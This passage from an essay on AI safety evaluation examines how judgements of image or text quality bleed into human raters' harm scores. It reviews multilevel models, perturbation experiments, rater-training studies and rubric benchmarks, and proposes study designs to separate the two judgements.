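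These corrections avoid one difficulty of adjusting safety for quality, because a computer can count words and headings almost without error but cannot count realism. They still share the problem of real dependence. A longer answer may be better because it contains a step that the shorter one left out, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. Correcting for length or style then removes part of the usefulness that the ranking is supposed to measure. This could do more damage in a safety ranking, where the extra sentences might include a warning that prevents an overdose.

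### A separate weight for each rater

Covariate adjustment in its simplest form uses one slope for all raters, but some people may react strongly to bad drawing while others ignore it. A multilevel model can estimate these differences, because it describes individual ratings and also how raters and outputs vary. For a harm label *S* and a quality label *Q* that rater *j* gives to output *i*, a simple version is

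*S*<sub>ij</sub> = *h*<sub>i</sub> + *a*<sub>j</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

*Q*<sub>ij</sub> = *q*<sub>i</sub> + *c*<sub>j</sub> + *f*<sub>ij</sub>

Output *i* has a level of harmful content *h*<sub>i</sub> and a quality *q*<sub>i</sub>. The terms *a*<sub>j</sub> and *c*<sub>j</sub> are how strict or generous rater *j* is on each question, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> and *f*<sub>ij</sub> are the remainders. The remainders may be correlated when one person gives both labels, for example because that person disliked the picture. The most important term is *b*<sub>j</sub>, the weight that rater *j* gives to quality when judging harm. In the model, these weights vary around an average, and fitting the model estimates both the average and the spread.

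Estimating both labels together has an advantage over treating a quality score as exact, because the model estimates *q*<sub>i</sub> from all raters' quality labels and carries the remaining uncertainty into its estimates of *b*<sub>j</sub>. For answers on a scale such as "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", it can also estimate the thresholds between levels, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that the levels are equally spaced.

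In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted models of this type to safety labels from 252 people on the 1,340 conversations in the two DICES sets. They coded each label as safe, unsure or unsafe. Their simplest model includes only differences between raters and between conversations. Taking logarithms of the paper's exponentiated figures gives standard deviations of about 0.85 between raters and 0.89 between conversations on the model's underlying scale. The labels therefore depended almost as much on the rater as on the conversation.

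Homan and colleagues also had severity grades, from "benign" to "extreme", for 656 of the conversations. Their model let the effect of severity vary by rater, using a single term written in the statistics software R as (severity | rater_id). With suitable data, (quality | rater_id) would likewise estimate the weight each rater gives to quality.

Raters differed in how strongly they reacted to severity. The average slope on the underlying scale was about 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between raters. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, 95% of raters fall between roughly 0.16 and 0.77. Nearly everyone was more likely to call severe conversations unsafe, but some reacted several times as strongly as others. Allowing for these differences improved the model's expected score for predicting new labels by 39 points, compared with 6 points for allowing ethnicity to interact with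 other characteristics. However, the share of variation the model explained rose only from 55.0% to 55.2%.

This is evidence that raters weigh harm differently, but it doesn't show whether they weigh quality differently, because Homan and colleagues had no quality scores. They also combined each person's 16 to 24 safety answers into one label. They suggest modelling the individual answers in future work. Such a model could include a quality question as another outcome.

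Each person has to rate many outputs of varying quality, and several people have to rate each output. If quality and the remaining error both have a standard deviation of 1, a weight estimated from 50 images, the number that each DIVE rater saw, has a standard error of about 0.14. A rater whose true weight is −0.20 would then be hard to distinguish from one who ignores quality. With 350 outputs, as in the smaller DICES set, the standard error falls to about 0.05. A multilevel model pulls imprecise estimates towards the average, which prevents extreme conclusions about individuals but can also hide unusual raters.

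Computation can be a problem too. Homan and colleagues report that their largest models took days to run unless they spread the work over several processors. They also report that such models fairly often fail to converge, meaning that repeated runs don't settle on the same answer. A model of two labels would have more to estimate.

Even with ideal data, the analyst can't use the model to determine how much of the average weight is carry-over. Each *b*<sub>j</sub> equals *γ* + *β*<sub>j</sub>, where *β*<sub>j</sub> is that rater's carry-over. If quality has the same effect on actual harm whoever is rating, *γ* cancels when the analyst compares two raters. The analyst can therefore find that one rater's carry-over is 0.3 points greater than another's, but not whether either is zero. With evidence that one group judges harm correctly, the analyst could use that group's weight as *γ*. Training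 in a safety policy isn't sufficient evidence, because trained raters may share the same reaction to bad drawing.

Any link between quality and content also affects the average weight. If a generator draws fights worse than landscapes, for example, the model may count the effect of violence as an effect of quality.

### Changing the quality on purpose

An experiment solves the problem of content by changing only the quality of the output. The researcher makes two versions of each output and randomly assigns raters to them. Any average difference in harm scores, beyond chance, must then come from the change in quality. None of the other methods isolates the causal effect of quality. Nisbett and Wilson used the same logic when they showed students the same lecturer behaving in one of two ways.

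Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, offer a practical model for text. They tested whether 25 automatic measures of text quality respond to the right faults. They wrote 34 templates for altering a text, each aimed at one of 18 criteria, in tasks such as translation and summarising. One template changes "We play badminton every evening" to "We badminton every evening play", which damages fluency but leaves the meaning recoverable. Another replaces a name, so that "Cameron is the director of Titanic" becomes "Kate is the director of Titanic", which is fluent but false. People also scored the altered texts, and for several types of change their scores did not match the automatic ones.

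A safety study could follow the same approach:

1. Choose scenes or answers that range from harmless to very harmful, and make a polished and a flawed version of each.
2. Ask one group of people whether the versions differ in quality, and another whether they show or state the same thing.
3. Randomly assign safety raters to versions, so that each sees a mixture of polished and flawed outputs but never both versions of the same one.
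4. Compare the harm scores of the two versions, separately for harmless and harmful content.

Including both harmless and harmful content matters because image quality may affect their harm scores differently. Bad drawing could make a picture of a dog look disturbing and a picture of a wound look less real, and the two effects could cancel out when averaged. The study also needs enough ratings. If individual harm scores have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.3 points with 80% probability takes about 175 independent ratings of each version. Ratings of the same scene or by the same person aren't independent, so the study would need more.

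Keeping the content fixed is the difficult step. If a warped face looks pained, as one did to a DIVE rater, the flawed version shows suffering that the polished one doesn't. In text, changing "take two tablets" to "perhaps take two tablets" makes the tone less confident, but it may also change the advice. The check in step 2 would catch some of these changes. It would be less useful where the flaw creates the harmful meaning, because no version with that flaw could have the same content as the polished one.

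The result also applies only to the flaws the researcher chose. For example, an experiment that adds extra limbs to images doesn't measure the effect of blur. To correct a comparison between two image models, the researcher would need to reproduce the faults that distinguish those models, in about the same proportions.

Even a perfect experiment on safety ratings estimates only the sum *γ* + *β*. Suppose flawed pictures get harm scores 0.30 points higher than polished versions of the same scenes. To split this difference into *γ* and *β*, the researcher needs a measure of harm that does not depend on the ratings, such as how many people a picture distresses. A separate group could see the pictures in ordinary use, without rating their safety, and report afterwards whether anything had upset them.

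The researcher would then have to convert distress into harm points. Among polished pictures, perhaps 10% of viewers are upset by those with a harm score of 1 and 20% by those with a score of 2, so each percentage point corresponds to 0.1 harm points. If flaws raise the share of upset viewers by one percentage point, they add 0.10 to the actual harm, and the other 0.20 is carry-over. If higher quality scores mean better pictures, *γ* is −0.10 and *β* is −0.20.

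Such a standard covers only the harms it measures. Researchers can't tell from people's distress whether a picture spreads a stereotype, or from their belief in a forged receipt how much money they lose. For rare and severe harms, such as help with a weapon, researchers can't wait for injuries and would have to rely on expert judgement. Those experts would also see how well the output was made, so researchers would need to check their judgements for carry-over from quality too.

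## Whether the fix belongs in the instructions or in the analysis

Wang and colleagues propose fixing the problem in the analysis of labels, but they also recommend asking raters about distortion separately. There are good arguments for both approaches. Evidence from neighbouring fields is relevant to both, but none of it tests safety judgements against quality judgements.

### The case for analysis

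Raters may not know what is influencing them. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings. People can't follow an instruction to ignore an influence they don't notice. Wang and colleagues add that evaluators control the questions and instructions but have "limited influence" over how raters fill in missing context. The DIVE rater who saw pain in a badly drawn face may not have been aware of judging quality.

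Telling raters to disregard drawing errors could also remove too much from the data, because fused bodies distress some viewers and the ratings would no longer show it. An analyst who has the unfiltered ratings can try several corrections and publish them all, but if raters hold back a reaction, the analyst can't recover it.

### The case for instructions and schema

An analyst can't adjust for something nobody recorded. DIVE, for example, has no quality score, so correcting its harm scores for quality would take another round of ratings.

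Unclear definitions are also cheapest to fix before rating starts. If a form doesn't specify whether a harmless distortion counts as harm, some raters will count it and others won't, and no regression can show which the developer wanted. Rewriting a sentence beforehand costs almost nothing, while repeating the task with 637 people at DIVE's rate of $22.50 per session would cost over $14,000 in payments alone. Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies, in which researchers examine the first disagreements and ask whether the task design caused them.

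Adjusting scores afterwards can also spoil correct ones. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, points out that an essay marker who is too strict on average may still have marked a particular essay correctly, so raising that mark makes it less accurate. A rater who usually overreacts to distorted pictures may also have judged one of them correctly. A correction based on average error may be good enough for comparing two image models, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to block a single picture.

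### Warnings and worked examples

The case for analysis assumes that instructions achieve little. Psychologists have tested two kinds of training, mostly on people who rate employees or teachers. Rater error training warns raters about patterns such as halo and leniency (scores that are too generous). Frame-of-reference training gives raters a shared standard by having them study the criteria, see examples of weak and strong performance on each, and practise scoring.

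Warnings can make ratings less accurate. Raczynski describes a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence, in which 72 students rated two instructors on 13 criteria. The students who received warnings showed less halo and leniency than the others. But the researchers treated an independent group's scores as accurate, and the warned students' scores were further from those than the scores of students with no training.

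*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) tested warnings and accuracy training, a form of frame-of-reference training, separately and together. The 108 raters received one, both or neither, and then scored videotaped performances. Accuracy training improved accuracy. Warnings reduced halo but did not improve accuracy, and raters who received both were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone.

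One explanation is that warned raters learn to spread their scores apart even when a person's real qualities go together. An instruction such as "do not let image quality affect your answer" could have the same effect, and raters might stop reporting harmful distortions as well as stop marking down harmless ones. Pulakos argued for directing raters' attention to the relevant behaviour instead, and drew on experiments in which people heard different sounds in each ear. Listeners detected about 80% of the target letters in the ear they attended to and 23% in the other.

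Meta-analyses support frame-of-reference training. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared four kinds of training. According to Raczynski, it covered 29 studies and found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and confirmed that the training works. It appeared to improve differential accuracy most, which is roughly whether a rater's scores on a criterion put people in the right order. Safety ratings need this too, since more harmful outputs should get higher harm scores.

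Frame-of-reference training doesn't always help. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive the training or not before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, but a trial of that size could easily miss a modest one.

Changing the rating form has been less successful in this field. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* concludes from earlier comparisons that modifying the scale has not been particularly useful. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, an experiment with 123 students and five formats, found that no format was consistently best. But changing a scale is a smaller change than giving quality its own question or task. In *RankME*, using separate tasks greatly changed how the scores were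 related.

In most of these studies, people judge other people's work, and many define accuracy as agreement with experts. If safety experts also overrate the harm in distorted pictures, training raters to match them would pass on the error.

### One definition or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which impose one definition, from descriptive ones, which invite raters' personal views. A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive guidelines, while a researcher who wants to know how opinions vary needs descriptive ones.

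In an experiment comparing descriptive and prescriptive instructions, researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and asked each group to label the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group said whether they personally found each post hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

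The short definition therefore produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. Similarly, in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a sentence telling raters to judge each criterion separately was not enough to make them do so. But higher agreement doesn't show that the labels were correct, and Röttger and colleagues tested only one topic, with 20 people per group. They also warn that guidelines can't eliminate personal judgement, because guidelines always have gaps and raters' implicit biases may persist even where the guidelines are explicit.

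By this distinction, DIVE's instructions were largely descriptive. A rater who found a melted face offensive and reported it was following them. The comments therefore can't show how the same raters would have responded with detailed guidelines on when a distortion counts as harm. Wang and colleagues base their doubts about instructions on a task that did not include such guidelines.

A prescriptive form can also collect information for later analysis. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record both the label and the guideline they applied to each item. If a rater cites the rule on graphic injury for a picture that contains only a smeared face, an analyst can find the case and check it. The record would be less useful when raters don't notice that quality is influencing them, because they may choose a plausible rule to justify a reaction they already had.

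### Unclear pictures and disputed ones

Chen and Zhang (2023) argue in *Judgment Sieve* that uncertainty in ratings has different sources that need different treatments. One source is ambiguity, where individual raters are unsure how to score an item. Another is disagreement, where raters give different answers even if each of them is certain.

Chen and Zhang measured ambiguity and disagreement separately by having raters mark a range of acceptable scores instead of a single point. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. Disagreement is high when the ranges overlap less than chance would predict for ranges of that width. Ambiguous items then get more context. For disputed items, small groups discuss their differences and write a new guideline for later raters.

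Chen and Zhang tested added context and new guidelines on two tasks, rating the toxicity of online comments and the similarity of word pairs, with 50 items per task and 25 workers per condition. The context for a comment was the earlier comment it replied to. In the most ambiguous 10% of items, context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for comments and 21.4% for word pairs. In the most disputed 10%, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for comments and 22.2% for word pairs.

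Each of these groups has only five items. Items that score highest partly by chance also tend to score lower when measured again, which would exaggerate the improvements. But the treatment meant for the other problem did not significantly reduce scores on the same items, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

Across all 50 items, however, the guidelines had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement. Context reduced ambiguity but seemed to raise disagreement slightly. In a simulation, giving each uncertain item the treatment that suited it lowered both averages, but not significantly.

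The distinction is still useful for distorted images. A caption might help if the picture is ambiguous and raters can't tell whether a smeared face shows pain. If they all see a deformed clown but disagree about whether disgust counts as harm, a guideline could settle the disagreement, but a caption won't. Like other measures of agreement, these two measures would not detect carry-over between quality and safety judgements if all raters share it.

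### Who writes the criteria

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of the instructions matters. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of chatbot replies, and people had already chosen the better reply in each pair. In many pairs, the worse reply looks more impressive because it is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. For each request, experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions without seeing the replies.

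Two people who judged 100 of the pairs chose the better reply 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics generated by the language model Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues report no human result without a rubric, so it is unclear how much the human-written rubrics helped and how much the generated ones misled. Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.4% without a rubric, 58.0% with its own and 85.3% with human-written ones, which suggests that good criteria help.

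These rubrics gave raters more help than general safety guidelines could. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. Raters using the human rubric checked whether the reply noted the missing rate, and that check alone is almost enough to identify the better reply.

On the roughly 80 safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash was much less accurate when the criteria omitted safety. It chose the right reply in 25% to 29% of pairs with generated rubrics, well below chance, and in 89% to 91% with human rubrics. In one example, a user wanted a detailed, fetishistic description of a celebrity's headless body. The human rubric required a refusal, but the generated one required details of the neck stump, so a correct refusal failed.

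Good rubrics did not remove the influence of quality. In one case, a language model marked a reply as failing an essential requirement but still preferred it because it explained the problem better. The benchmark collects only one overall preference, so it doesn't test whether raters can rate safety and quality separately.

### Whether better outputs will end the problem

Fixing the instructions or the analysis may soon become unnecessary if image generators stop producing distorted faces. Wang and colleagues expect that "many quality concerns will dissipate" as output quality improves. They offer no data on this, but they are probably right about extra limbs and fused bodies.

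But improvement in output quality also makes comparisons misleading, because carry-over from quality to safety judgements can make a model with fewer distortions look safer than it is. This bias will persist in comparisons between successive models as long as quality keeps rising.

Better outputs can also do more harm. In *FVH-Bench*, the image generators that followed prompts most closely tended to produce the most harmful images. In text, polished writing can make dangerous content harder to notice, and improving the writing won't solve that problem. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed the most factual errors in the most assertive writing.

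Even small flaws could still matter. Raczynski describes contrast error, in which a rater scores one piece of work relative to the others instead of on its own. If nearly every picture is flawless, a slightly crooked hand may seem more disturbing than it would have among DIVE's pictures. This is a guess, but a study could easily test it.

Wang and colleagues' exception for defects that affect under-represented groups is another reason for doubt. They don't report quality scores by group, so their study doesn't show how large any quality gap between groups is or how long it will last. Covariate adjustment could hide such a gap. Suppose a generator's pictures of one ethnic group score 3 out of 5 for quality, its pictures of everyone else score 4.5, and raters treat the difference as a harm. Comparing models as if all pictures were equally good would remove that harm from the safety score. Developers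 should therefore report quality for each group before they adjust for it.

### Matching the fix to the cause

Safety and quality ratings can become entangled for several reasons, and no single remedy addresses them all.

| Cause | Example | What can help | What will not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping definitions | A wrong date counts as both unhelpful and harmful | Rewriting the definitions before rating starts | More raters using the same form |
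| Halo | A confident tone makes a wrong dose seem safe | Worked examples, separate tasks and time to check facts; adjustment for what remains | High agreement between raters; a warning alone |
| Real dependence | A better forgery deceives more people | Outside evidence of harm, so that the analysis keeps the effect | Telling raters to ignore quality; adjusting for all of its effect |
| Differing weights | Melted faces upset one rater and not another | A detailed guideline if the developer wants one standard; a multilevel model if it wants to study opinions | A majority vote, which conceals the difference |
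| Unclear content | A smeared face might show pain | More context, or an "unsure" option | Statistical adjustment, which cannot establish what the picture shows |

Overlapping definitions of safety and quality can be fixed only by changing the rating form. Where safety and quality really do depend on each other, raters are right to report it, so the fix belongs mainly in the analysis. Halo effects need both approaches, since training may reduce them without removing them. Adding a separate quality question also involves both, because it changes the form so that the analysis can adjust for quality.

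### An evaluation that records quality and adjusts for it

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new image model is safer than the old one. With invented figures, the evaluation could run as follows:

1. The developer writes guidelines under which a visual defect counts as harm only if it would distress viewers or makes the picture appear to show something harmful. Worked examples include the five-legged setter on the lawn, which scores 0 for harm.
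2. A few raters try the guidelines on 50 pictures, and the developer rewrites any rule that causes confusion.
3. Both models generate pictures for the same 600 prompts. Five people score each picture for harm from 0 to 4 and record the guideline they applied. Five other people score its visual quality from 1 to 5.
4. The old model averages 0.90 for harm and 2.5 for quality. The new one averages 0.70 and 4.0.
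5. The developer repairs the defects in 100 of the old model's pictures and checks that the content is otherwise the same. New raters score the originals and the repaired versions, with ten ratings of each and nobody seeing both versions of a picture. The repaired versions are one point better in quality and 0.16 points lower in harm.
6. Other people view the pictures without rating them and report any distress. Their answers suggest that 0.04 of the 0.16 is real harm.

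The remaining 0.12 per quality point is carry-over. The models differ by 1.5 quality points, so carry-over accounts for 0.18 of the 0.20 gap in their harm scores, and the new model's real advantage is about 0.02. Adjusting for the full 0.16 would make the new model look 0.04 worse than the old one, because it would also remove the effect of the distress that the old model's defects caused.

The result is also uncertain. If the standard error is 0.03 for each model's average harm score and 0.05 for the carry-over estimate, the 95% interval for the new model's advantage runs from about −0.15 to 0.19, so the developer can't claim that the new model is safer, even though the unadjusted scores seemed to show a clear improvement.

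If the raters had followed the guidelines perfectly, repairing the pictures would have lowered the harm score by only 0.04. The score fell by more than that, so picture quality still had some effect on the harm ratings despite the guidelines, and the analysis has to remove it.

### An experiment to compare the remedies

The evaluation above uses both remedies, so it can't show which one does more. A factorial experiment could, because it tests every combination of several changes. This one would vary three things:

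- **Picture quality:** each scene has a polished version and a flawed one.
- **Instructions:** raters get ordinary instructions, a warning to ignore quality, or detailed guidelines with worked examples and feedback.
- **Questions:** raters score only harm, or score harm and visual defects separately.

Each combination of instructions and questions has its own group of raters, making six groups. Every rater sees both polished and flawed pictures, but never two versions of the same scene.

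The scenes should range from harmless to violent. In half of them, the flaw, such as an extra leg on a dog, should be harmless under a written policy. In the other half, it should add to the harm, as when a rendering error makes a face look flayed. Without the second kind, raters could get perfect results by ignoring every flaw. The policy also sets a correct score for each picture, so researchers can measure accuracy directly. Measuring accuracy matters because the warnings in Bernardin and Pence's experiment reduced halo but made the ratings less accurate.

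If Wang and colleagues are right that raters can't separate safety from output quality, harmless flaws should raise harm scores by a similar amount in all six groups. If detailed guidelines work, harmless flaws should raise harm scores less, while harmful flaws still receive higher scores. A warning might reduce the effect of both kinds of flaw. The separate question about defects could help raters keep the two judgements apart, or it could draw their attention to flaws they would have missed. Randomising the order of the two questions would help to show which.

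The same ratings could test the fix in the analysis. Another panel would score every picture for quality, and researchers would use half the scenes to estimate how quality affects harm scores under ordinary instructions. They would then use that estimate to adjust the ordinary-instruction scores for the other half, and check whether the adjusted scores were closer to the correct ones than the unadjusted scores from raters with detailed guidelines. Adjusting the scores from raters with detailed guidelines too would show whether the two fixes work better together.

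Suppose harmless flaws raise harm scores by 0.30 points under ordinary instructions, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 0.15 in another group. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, each group needs about 2,800 ratings of the scenes with harmless flaws and as many of the other scenes. The total is roughly 33,000 ratings, or about 670 people judging 50 pictures each. Differences in how strongly raters react to flaws would raise the total somewhat, but the experiment would be only a little larger than DIVE.
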